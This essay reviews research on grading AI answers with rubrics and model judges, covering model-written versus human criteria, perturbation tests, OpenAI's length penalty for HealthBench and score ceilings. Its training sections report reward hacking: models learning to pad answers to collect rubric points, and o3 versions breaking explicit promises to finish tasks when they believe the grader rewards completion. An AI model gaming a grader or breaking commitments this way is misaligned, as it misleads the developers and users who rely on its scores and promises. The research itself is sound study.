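| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Criteria the judges wrote themselves raised accuracy by 19 points for DeepSeek but by less than 7 for every other judge. Criteria written by people added another 22 to 28 points.

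The study's scores of 40% to 50% for ordinary judges, 56.8% for self-written rubrics and about 85% for human rubrics come from different sets of models. The first range covers the two weakest judges in the table and six *reward models*, which developers train to predict the answers people prefer. Gemini 3 Flash scored 56.8% with criteria generated by a method called Auto-Rubric and 56.4% with no rubric, so the method improved its score by almost nothing. With human criteria, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek scored highest, at about 85%, while GPT-4o mini reached only 73.4%.

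Generating more criteria didn't help. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when the number of sampled rubrics rose from 4 to 32. By contrast, just two human-written criteria, picked at random, raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy to 75.4%.

Zhang and colleagues also asked two people to judge 100 of the pairs. The two judges were right 92% of the time with criteria written by people, but only 61% of the time with criteria written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% with the human criteria and 54% with its own. Since people also did badly with Gemini's criteria, most of the fault must lie in the criteria. But nobody measured how well the two people would have done without a rubric.

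### Omission and misapplication

A judge can reach the wrong verdict because its rubric leaves out what matters. One user asked "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gave no interest rate. The human-written criteria required an answer to identify the missing rate, avoid guessing it and ask for it. The model-written criteria were about the arithmetic. One answer asked for the rate, and the other assumed 3% and calculated a total. A judge that applied the model-written criteria perfectly would choose the second answer, which is worse.

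Omissions reduced accuracy most on safety. Gemini 3 Flash judged 25.3% of the safety pairs correctly with its own criteria and 91.3% with human ones. In one case the right response was to refuse, but the model-written criteria rewarded an answer for including the details the user had requested.

A judge can also misapply a sound rubric. Another user needed to fix a program that places planets at random, and the human-written rubric required a complete replacement for the faulty function. One answer supplied the whole function and the other only a fragment. The judge wrote that the fragment failed the requirement, but still preferred it because it was better explained. Rewriting the rubric is unlikely to fix this. Grading each criterion separately would be safer, because a program would then combine the verdicts and the judge couldn't override them.

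To measure omissions, Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria generated by five rubric-writing methods with the human criteria. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. The paper calls these hallucinations, which is too harsh, because two criteria matched only if they tested almost exactly the same thing. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated a sample of criteria and classed 17.9% of the model-written ones as irrelevant, compared with 10.1% of the human ones. Most of the unmatched criteria are probably relevant but don't test what makes one answer better than another.

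### Why accuracy stops near 85%

Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining 15% to misapplied criteria and to real ambiguity about which answer is better. The two human judges' results support misapplied criteria as an explanation. On only 100 pairs, they were right 9 percentage points more often than Gemini with the same criteria, so 85% is not the limit of accuracy with rubrics.

The human criteria also contain mistakes. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-OSS-120B as a judge on all 1,147 pairs, once with the human criteria and once with criteria their system had learned from other pairs. The judge was wrong on 194 pairs with the human criteria, but it got 152 of these right with the learned criteria. If neither reply had been clearly better in those 194 pairs, it would have got about half of them right. In one pair, the user wanted a polite email saying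 they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human criteria rewarded completeness, so they favoured a reply padded with topics the user hadn't mentioned.

Nor does 85% mean that a judge with a good rubric marks 85% of answers correctly, since the judges only compared answers in pairs.

### Whether the hard pairs exaggerate the gap

RubricBench's results exaggerate the advantage of human-written rubrics over model-written ones. In Sun and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-120B with no rubric scored 55.2% on RubricBench but averaged 87.0% on three broader collections of answer pairs, where no rubric could add 27 points because only 13 remain.

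Self-written criteria also lowered GPT-OSS-120B's average on the broader collections, from 87.0% to 78.5%, so their weakness doesn't come from the selection. Sun and colleagues didn't test human criteria on those collections, so the human advantage on ordinary pairs is unknown.

RubricBench's pairs are also difficult because many of the worse answers are longer or better presented. Equally polished analyses that differ in the quality of their reasoning would be difficult to compare for a different reason, and with such pairs the gap between human-written and model-written rubrics might be larger or smaller.

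### How to get better criteria from a model

Models can write rubrics cheaply enough to cover thousands of questions, and these rubrics are much better when the model is given more than the question. Researchers have tried adding pairs of answers, rubrics for similar questions, and an expert's solution.

Sun and colleagues used 36,591 pairs of answers in which one was already marked as better. They showed a model each pair and asked which criterion would distinguish the two answers. They collected the results in a bank of about a thousand criteria, from which a small trained program picks six for each new request and weights them. GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench with these criteria, compared with 83.1% with criteria written by people and 59.0% with criteria it wrote itself. When the researchers asked the model what makes a good answer, instead of what separates the two, accuracy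 fell to 73.5%. Both answers often meet criteria such as clarity, so those criteria don't show which answer is better.

The learned criteria also worked with four other judges, which scored between 77.4% and 82.4%. But the training pairs came from a collection that also supplied pairs to RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, yet the system may still have learned the preferences of the people who labelled that collection.

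Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, had a small model, Qwen3-14B, write grading criteria for medical questions from HealthBench and compared them with the physicians' criteria. One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The physicians' rubric covered the signs of specific complications and what to do while waiting for transport, and it deducted points for advising manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself. The model's ten criteria were mostly general warnings. Five had point values with the wrong sign, and an answer that met all ten would score zero. For example, one criterion deducted five points from an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care".

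Such errors probably help explain why physicians' own answers averaged −0.04 under the model's rubrics and 0.37 under the physicians'. When Dhole and Agichtein gave the model 20 similar questions with physicians' rubrics as examples, the average under the model's rubrics rose to 0.41, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.43 to 0.55. Training the model on physicians' rubrics raised the correlation only to 0.46. With the examples, the model missed fewer of the physicians' criteria but repeated its own more often, so the same point was counted twice.

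An expert's solution may help most, as the official answers did in Lin's examinations. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) had a model turn business-school instructors' solutions into checklists for 615 questions. Three experienced graders wrote their own checklists for ten answers and marked those answers before seeing the generated checklists. They rated every generated checklist acceptable or mainly acceptable. The automatic score was within 10 percentage points of a grader's score 40% of the time, while two graders' scores were that close to each other 47% of the time.

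Ten answers is a small sample, and "mainly acceptable" is a weak standard. Patel and colleagues also point out that a judge with a checklist generally doesn't look for false or unsupported claims that the checklist doesn't cover. The instructors had already done the analysis, so the model only had to divide it into criteria.

### Subjects that need specialist knowledge

Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (*Learning to Judge*, 2026) had five models of the GPT-4o generation write criteria for judging four kinds of text. On average across the models, 82% to 91% of their distinct criteria for dialogue and general requests corresponded to human ones, compared with 49% to 73% for summaries of news and of biomedical papers.

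Applying the criteria can also be difficult. When the models used criteria written by people, their scores correlated with people's scores at 0.8 to 0.9 on dialogue and general requests, about 0.5 on news summaries and less than 0.3 on biomedical summaries. A judge without knowledge of the subject can't detect that a summary has left out an important finding, whoever wrote the criterion. These models are old, and newer ones have more medical knowledge, but evaluators in specialist fields should still test the criteria and the judge separately.

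### Good answers that the author didn't foresee

It is hard to write criteria for analysis because a good answer may use an argument that the rubric's author never considered. Suppose a third person answers the question about free buses: "There may be nothing to explain. Traffic in this city often moves by 5% between January and June." This may be the best of the three answers, but a strict judge would give it 0 out of 10 because it names no other cause, proposes no comparison with another city and doesn't mention the new passengers.

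A broader criterion, such as "gives a sound reason to doubt that free buses caused the fall", would credit this answer. But the judge would then have to decide what counts as sound, which the checklist was supposed to make easier. Broad criteria can be fairer to original answers than narrow ones, but they are harder to apply consistently because they depend more on the judge.

Under German examination law, an examiner must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and well argued, even when it departs from the model solution. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, found no automatic grader that had been tested on such solutions. Nagl proposes that the automatic grader should flag unforeseen approaches and leave the decision to the examiner.

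Pairwise comparison avoids part of the problem because nobody has to list the good arguments in advance. Nagl cites an experiment that used legal answers written at three levels of quality. Attorneys' pairwise comparisons recovered the intended order better than rubric scores did. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, suggests listing mistakes instead, since they are often easier to foresee than good arguments. For example, the bus rubric penalizes stating as fact that free buses caused the fall, and this penalty is fair to all three answers.

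### Criteria that are easy to check

People who write rubrics also tend to keep the criteria that are easy to verify. RubricBench's reviewers removed subjective and ambiguous items, as did Peng and colleagues, who dropped about 6% of the criteria they audited. This makes sense for testing judges, but a criterion such as "weighs the competing explanations convincingly" would be among the first removed, and it may be the one that matters most in an analysis.

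The easy criteria can then decide the result. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) studied the scores three readers had given 24 essays by language models and six by students, using a Korean rubric with 16 criteria. The models' average was 18.35 points higher out of 100. Spelling and a suitable tone accounted for 8.19 of those points, although neither shows who argued better. Rubrics written by models can have the same problem when they list topics to mention. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns rubric writers against lists in which every item has the form "the response mentions A".

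One remedy is to read some answers before settling the criteria. Siro and colleagues cite earlier research on "criteria drift", in which people often worked out their criteria only while reading a model's output. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) automates this for spreadsheet tasks by applying a draft rubric to several attempts at the same task. If a good attempt fails a criterion, the criterion may be unfair. If two attempts differ in an important way and receive the same verdicts, a criterion is missing.

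The finished rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the original file alone. The system had also seen how the correct spreadsheet differed from the original, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reading attempts. In a more direct test, AI reviewers examined 19 repairs that the system made only when it had attempts from three different model families. They judged that 11 improved the rubric and four made it worse. Some of the failed repairs had changed the rubric to accept a mistake that all three models made.

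## Whether the score falls when an answer is damaged or padded

If someone spoils a good answer, its rubric score should fall. Researchers can check this without human marks by taking an answer that a judge has already scored, damaging it in a known way, and having the judge score it again with the same rubric. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026) ran this *perturbation test* on the HealthBench benchmark and on WildBench, which consists of difficult requests from real users. Reversing the meaning of sentences lowered scores sharply, but adding irrelevant text lowered them much less.

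### Three ways to spoil an answer

The tests reverse sentences, delete them at random or add irrelevant ones. The free-bus checklist shows why each change can affect a rubric score differently. Answer A scored 8 out of 10, with 5 points for naming petrol prices as another possible cause and 3 for proposing a comparison.

| Change to answer A | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Reverse a sentence: "Petrol prices can't have kept drivers at home" | 3 |
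| Delete the sentence about petrol prices | 3 |
| Add a sentence: "The city bought its first bus in 1912" | 8 |

Sharma and colleagues report the effect of damage as a slope, the change in score per unit of damage. The slopes for reversal were about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If the score and the share of reversed sentences both run from 0 to 1, reversing a tenth of the sentences lowers a HealthBench score by about 0.038. An answer that starts with a higher score can lose more points, so WildBench's steeper slope doesn't make it the better benchmark.

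With irrelevant additions, the researchers often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter. This result is hard to compare with the slopes. An answer that starts at 0.5 loses a quarter of its score when it drops by 0.125, and at a slope of −0.38, reversing about a third of its sentences would do that, which is close to 35%. The plain-language summary of *RubricRobustness* gives clearer evidence of a difference, reporting that the judges reliably caught reversed answers but often failed to penalise filler.

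It isn't obvious how many points an answer should lose for filler. A medical answer that is one-third filler is tiresome to read, but its advice is still sound, whereas reversed advice could hurt someone. Human marks for the same padded answers would provide a standard for judging the model's deductions.

The judges in Chen and colleagues' study missed most of the subtler edits that mattered, so a judge that detects a reversed sentence may still miss the removal of "probably".

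### Reversing the criterion instead

A judge might mark down a reversed answer because it reads oddly and largely ignore the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), not to be confused with Zheng and colleagues' similarly named paper, tests this by keeping the answer unchanged and reversing the criterion. Across 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the judge's verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of cases for answers from Gemma models and 32.2% for those from Llama models.

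These figures probably make the judge look worse than it was, because some verdicts should stay the same when a criterion is reversed. For example, an answer that never mentions a doctor fails both "advises seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". Someone would have to mark the answers by hand against the reversed criteria to find out how often this happened.

### Deletion and padding in research reports

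*RubricAtlas* (2026) covers longer texts, using 30 research reports that three AI agents wrote on ten tasks. Two judges scored how well each report dealt with a set of questions. When the researchers deleted every passage that answered one question, the average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. Scores for questions whose answers were left intact barely changed, so the judges were reacting to the missing analysis and not just to a shorter report. However, of the 27 questions tested, seven scored no lower after the deletions with the first judge, and five scored no lower with the second.

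Padding the reports had no detectable effect on their scores, whether the researchers made them 40% longer with text from an unrelated subject or repeated some of the paragraphs. The researchers also had the judges re-mark the unchanged reports, and the first judge's scores fell by 2.5 points. Without that control, they could have mistaken the drop for a penalty on padding. With only 30 reports, they can't rule out that padding raises the score by up to about 3 points.

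### Why filler costs so little

Most criteria reward an answer for including something. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from *RubricHub* (2026), a large collection of model-written rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of facts, disclaimers or stylistic features carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6%. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

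An extra sentence therefore has many more ways to gain points than to lose them. Answer A's score would rise from 8 to 10 if it added that some new passengers may have walked before, and would not fall if it added the date of the city's first bus. A writer who hasn't seen the rubric scores best by mentioning anything that might be on it.

A rubric can forbid irrelevant material, but such a criterion usually deducts the same number of points for one stray sentence as for thirty. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that the imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer needs but not every way it might mislead. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* suggests listing mistakes, which can still work because a given question usually has only a few common ones.

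### OpenAI's charge for length

OpenAI now corrects its HealthBench scores for length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a *system card* (a company's report on how it tested a model), explains the rule. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. Longer answers lose 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 extra characters, and shorter ones gain at the same rate:

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

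OpenAI estimated this rate by running several of its models at different levels of wordiness. These are the results for four models:

| Model | Raw score | Average length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 47.9 | 1,724 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 1,922 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.7 | 1,567 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 1,514 | 55.0 |

The length adjustment adds 2.99 points for every 500 characters below 2,000. Luna's answers are 433 characters below that mark, so Luna gains 2.6 points, while GPT-5.5 Instant gains 0.5. This moves Luna from 0.2 points behind GPT-5.5 Instant to 1.9 points ahead. OpenAI writes that Luna improved on GPT-5.5 Instant in every health evaluation, but on HealthBench itself this is true only of the adjusted scores. The adjustment also triples Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 Instant, from 1.2 points to 3.6.

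The rate is 3.92 points for HealthBench Hard, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional (which covers clinicians' questions) and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. The Consensus rate is probably low because scores are already around 95, which leaves little room for extra text to raise them. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment barely changes Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 Instant, which is 15.9 points before it and 15.6 after.

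### Whether the charge penalises useful detail

OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers may be better when they contain additional valuable information, but its length penalty doesn't distinguish that information from filler. Another 500 characters raise the adjusted score only if they add more than 2.99 points to the raw score. If a paragraph of that length on warning signs adds five points, it still raises the adjusted score. A paragraph on why one diagnosis is likelier than another lowers the adjusted score by almost three points if no criterion covers it, even though the raw score wouldn't change. The penalty is therefore most harmful when a good answer goes beyond its rubric, which is a particular problem for open-ended analysis.

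The rate is also too high if it is meant to remove only the benefit of padding. A model that writes more adds useful facts as well as filler, and OpenAI's estimate includes the points from both. Longer answers score higher partly because they are more complete, as Lin argued about examination answers.

A straight-line rule also gives absurd results far from 2,000 characters. On HealthBench Hard, a blank answer that met no criteria would gain 15.7 points, while GPT-5.3 Instant's adjusted score is 20.2. On HealthBench, an excellent report of 10,000 characters would lose 48 points. This matters little for the models OpenAI compares, whose answers average between 1,450 and 2,920 characters, but the rule wouldn't suit long reports.

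OpenAI publishes the raw score and average length beside each adjusted score, so readers can see how much the adjustment changes the score. It might be fairer to give every model the same length limit. Each model would then have to select what to include, and nobody would need to estimate a rate for the adjustment.

### Training a model on a rubric

Developers also use rubrics to train models, which is one reason scores can bunch near the top of the scale. Gaps in a rubric then matter more, because training reinforces whatever earns points.

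One way to raise a rubric score is to have a strong model write high-scoring answers for a weaker one to imitate. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in a pilot study reported in *ClinAlign*. They gave GPT-5.1 the rubrics for 3,000 HealthBench questions, along with a draft and a clinician's ideal answer to each, and told it to "maximize the HealthBench rubric score". They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the resulting 9,000 answers. Its score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but it showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 other HealthBench questions. The first result alone would have suggested that the model had become better at giving medical advice.

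Lyu and colleagues had more success with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The training questions came from outside HealthBench. GPT-5.1 drafted the rubrics, and physicians revised them. Training with the revised rubrics raised the small model's HealthBench score from 40.6 to 51.0, while training with the unrevised drafts raised it to only 46.9.

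The model also improved on tests outside medicine. Its creative-writing score on Arena-Hard-v2, another automatically graded test, rose from 13.2 to 55.3. Lyu and colleagues think it had become better at following users' intentions and organising its answers. Such a large gain in creative writing from medical training could also mean that the model had picked up a style that automatic graders favour. Its score on a test of medical reasoning rose much less, from 39.2 to 46.1.

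### Higher rubric scores and lower ratings

*RubricHub* reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on its collection of rubrics scored 69.3 on HealthBench, beating GPT-5. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions with rubrics from the same collection, then examined whether its answers had really improved.

Some of the apparent progress came from mistakes by the judge that supplied the training scores. When that judge was GPT-4o mini, three frontier models checked the medical criteria it had newly marked as met. All three rejected 39% of these verdicts early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges passed answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points that an answer only implied, and accepted related ideas in place of the right ones.

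Using the stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. With the rubric in front of them, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
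| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. It contained more factual claims, and more of them were wrong.

The judges without the rubric weren't neutral either. They were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none, which put the kind of answer that the training produced at a disadvantage. The experiment shows that the result depends heavily on the grading standard, but it can't settle which model gives better advice, because no physicians compared the two models' answers.

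The overall rating fell less on HealthBench questions, from 4.64 to 4.41, while the HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 and the average answer length rose from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. With OpenAI's length penalty, the score would have risen only from 20.8 to 22.2. Most of the gain therefore disappears if the size of the penalty is right for this model, which is uncertain because OpenAI estimated it on its own models.

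### Learning what the grader wants

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to act on its beliefs about the grader. As long as the grader rewards good work, such a model behaves just like one that has learned to do what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles and memos. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other learned the reverse. Both copies then did coding tasks in which they could break an explicit promise in order to finish.

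The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The model's beliefs about the grader affected its behaviour far more after further reinforcement learning.

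To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also used it on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. The study shows why, when the grader's preferences differ from the user's, a high score from the same kind of grader is weak evidence that a model will do good work. It didn't use rubrics for written analysis, so it can't show how often training on such rubrics teaches models to please the grader.

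### Telling better answers from better scores

Training on a rubric can still improve a model's answers. If physicians' criteria reward mentioning warning signs and asking for missing information, a model that learns to do both gives better advice.

Some evidence from outside the rubric suggests that health answers have improved. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to health conversations with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses from people and models, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's above both the physicians' and the older models'. OpenAI turns physicians' feedback into rubrics, but it doesn't say how much of the improvement came from training on them. The panel rated completeness among other qualities, so thorough answers had an advantage there too.

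A more direct test would compare a model before and after training on rubrics. Physicians who had never seen the criteria would choose between equally long answers from the two versions, and researchers would count the factual errors in each. They could also leave some criteria out of the training. If experts write 20 criteria for each kind of question and the training uses ten, a model that has really improved should also do better on the other ten.

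It would also help to ask questions on which the usual rubric points no longer apply. For example, a model may have trained on many rubrics like the one for free buses, which reward naming another possible cause. A new question could say that the city chose the districts with free buses by lottery, and that traffic fell only in those districts. Petrol prices would then be a poor explanation, because they would have affected every district. A model that has learned to weigh evidence should say so, while one that has only learned to collect rubric points would probably suggest petrol prices anyway.

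## When every summary scores near the maximum

Scores also bunch near the top in everyday use. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), at the software company ServiceNow, checked whether newer and cheaper models could summarise documents for its products. In *Preserving What Matters*, they report that their judge gave every model nearly the same high marks, which were little help in choosing one. They designed a new score that spreads the models out, but they didn't test whether people prefer the summaries that score higher on it.

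### Eight models with almost the same score

The researchers had eight models summarise 445 contracts. GPT-4.1 then rated each summary for faithfulness, completeness, understandability and *hallucination* (claims that the source doesn't support). The maximum hallucination score means that GPT-4.1 found no such claims. The eight models' average hallucination scores differed by only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

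Hallucination scores were also near the maximum on three public collections of scientific papers, government reports and patents. In these tests with five models, every average was at least 9.97 out of 10. On screenshots with text in ten languages, the averages were all between 9.95 and 10.

The eight models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2024 and 2025. If they already score this close to the maximum, a newer, better model could score only slightly higher on the same test.

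### Scoring main points and details separately

The new method begins with the source document. GPT-4.1 lists the document's facts and labels each one a main point or a supporting detail. It then checks which of them a summary conveys. The *fact preservation score* rewards main points and penalises details:

score = (main points in the summary ÷ main points in the source) × (1 − details in the summary ÷ details in the source)

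One source was a Windows settings page about camera access. GPT-4.1 found four main points in it, including that camera access is on, and three supporting details. A summary by one of ServiceNow's own models conveyed two main points and one detail, so it scored 2/4 × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 0.33. GPT-4o's summary conveyed three main points and two details, so it scored 3/4 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.25. The judge's hallucination scores for the two summaries were 0.98 and 0.99.

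GPT-4o got the lower score although it conveyed more of the main points. It also included details such as the fact that some desktop apps may still use the camera when the setting is off, which a reader worried about privacy would want to know. A summary that conveyed all seven facts would score 0, the same as a blank page. Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the score suits short briefings better than regulatory filings or audit reports, where readers need the details.

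Two companion scores work the same way. One counts the main and secondary questions a summary answers, and the other counts the recorded facts it keeps about people, products and other entities.

### What the restored spread measures

On the contracts, the fact preservation score did separate the models:

| Model | Hallucination | Faithfulness | Completeness | Fact preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
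| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.16 |

Most of the spread comes from GPT-4o. Without it, the range shrinks from 0.34 to 0.11. The new score also ranks the models in the same order as the old completeness score, apart from one tie. Fahimi and colleagues argue that a team relying on the old scores would pay for a larger model than it needs, but GPT-4.1 mini already came first on completeness.

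A score can distinguish models only if the gaps between them are large compared with the chance variation from one document to the next, and the study gives no margins of error. A wider range alone isn't enough, because doubling every gap in the completeness column would widen the range without adding any information.

On a second set, 235 screenshots from bug reports, the new score did change the order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first of the eight models on completeness but seventh on fact preservation. Human-written summaries came second to last on fact preservation and last on the question score. People may have written worse summaries than the models, or the scores may penalise details that people include for good reason. Fahimi and colleagues leave the comparison with human preferences to future work. Until someone makes that comparison, a team could report the shares of main points and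 details separately and decide for itself how much detail it wants.

### Why scores reach a ceiling

A ceiling can have several causes, and the right remedy depends on which of them is at work.

| Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The questions are easy | Much weaker models also score near the top |
| Every model meets certain criteria | Those criteria barely vary, while others still separate the models |
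| The judge is lenient | People, or a stricter judge, find many faults that it missed |
| The scale is vague | Marks spread out when each level gets a concrete definition |
| Developers trained towards the rubric | Scores are lower on equally hard criteria that the training didn't use |
| The answers are equally good | Experts who haven't seen the marks find no consistent difference either |

One way to separate these causes is to have the same judge grade different answers. Mehrabi and colleagues did this after their judges gave high, closely bunched marks to human-written reference texts. The same judges gave lower and more varied marks to the output of real translation and summarisation systems. The judges could use more of the scale, so the good reference texts had caused the ceiling.

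The reverse test is to keep the same answers and change the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), four judges marked the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. The two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale, while the two Qwen judges gave marks close to 10, so the ceiling in this case came from the judge.

Marking each quality separately can reveal both a lenient judge and an easy requirement. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) had five judges rate customer-service models on five qualities. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave higher average marks than the others on every quality, which suggests leniency. All the judges gave their highest marks for compliance with company policy, and for most judges those marks also varied least, which suggests that nearly every model meets this requirement.

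A lenient judge does the most harm when a rubric mainly lists mistakes, because each mistake it misses makes the answer look better than it is. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges gave higher marks than human experts on such a rubric.

The evidence on vague scales is less direct. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, studied emotional-support conversations and rewrote a rubric so that judges could count specific behaviours. The spread between strong judges' marks fell by 85%, but the marks of a small Qwen model hardly changed. Clearer definitions therefore helped judges that could apply them to agree, but the study did not test whether their marks separated the answers.

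The scale also affects how often judges give the top mark. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), judges using an unusual scale from 0.74 to 1.48 gave the maximum about a third of the time when the evaluation was in English, 39% of the time in Japanese and 14% in Chinese. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges' scores cluster towards the ends of graded scales, and suggest using fewer levels as a partial remedy. A scale with fewer levels is easier to apply, but it can't separate two good answers that both belong in the top level.

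ServiceNow's hallucination scores are probably near the maximum for two reasons. The top mark requires only that the source supports every claim, which a competent summary usually achieves. The judge may also have missed errors. When GPT-4.1 checked the contract summaries fact by fact, it judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had represented 95% of the facts accurately, even though Gemini's hallucination score rounded to 1.00. Having people grade a sample of the summaries would show which check was right.

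### How many criteria it takes to separate two good models

If a model meets a criterion with probability *p*, each verdict is either 1 or 0, with variance *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0.0475 when it is 95%. Because verdicts vary less near the top, a gap of a given size is easier to detect there, but the gaps are also smaller.

To find out how many criteria are needed, set the gap between two models equal to 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance:

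number per model = 1.96² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For pass rates of 95% and 96%, this gives 3.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,300 criteria per model. Even then, the observed gap would fall below the threshold about half the time by chance. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 6,700 criteria per model.

The better model in each row below fails half as many criteria as the other one:

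| True pass rates | Criteria needed per model |
|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 96 |
| 90% and 95% | 211 |
| 98% and 99% | 1,133 |

Halving the failures is a big improvement in every row, but detecting it takes almost twelve times as many criteria in the last row as in the first.

These numbers assume that the verdicts are independent, but verdicts on the same answer usually aren't. A model that misunderstands a question will fail several criteria at once. If each answer has ten criteria and the correlation between their verdicts is 0.2, the number of criteria needed rises from 3,300 to about 9,200, spread over some 920 answers. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, because a hard question then lowers both scores.

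### How a lenient judge shrinks the gap

The calculation so far assumes a judge that makes no mistakes. Now suppose that the judge passes every criterion that an answer meets, and also 70% of those it doesn't meet. The pass rate it reports is:

reported rate = *p* + 0.7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.7 + 0.3*p*

Models with true rates of 80% and 90% then appear to score 94% and 97%. The second model still makes half as many mistakes, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3, and detecting it takes about 365 criteria instead of 96.

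If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria an answer meets and never passes an unmet one, the reported rate is 0.95*p*, where *p* is the true rate. A flawless model would score 95%, and someone who saw several models with that score might conclude that they all had the same weakness.

Most judges fail some criteria that were met and pass some that weren't. If a judge passes a share *a* of met criteria and a share *b* of unmet ones, the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by *a* − *b*. Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, passed 99.9% of met criteria and 10.4% of unmet ones, so it would shrink a 10-point gap only to about 9. A judge has to be much more lenient than that to produce a ceiling on its own.

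Someone who knows *a* and *b* from human-marked examples can work backwards, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

true rate = (reported rate − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)

For the lenient judge, (0.94 − 0.70) ÷ 0.30 gives the true 80%. But dividing by 0.30 also multiplies chance variation by 3.3, so the correction can't restore the lost precision.

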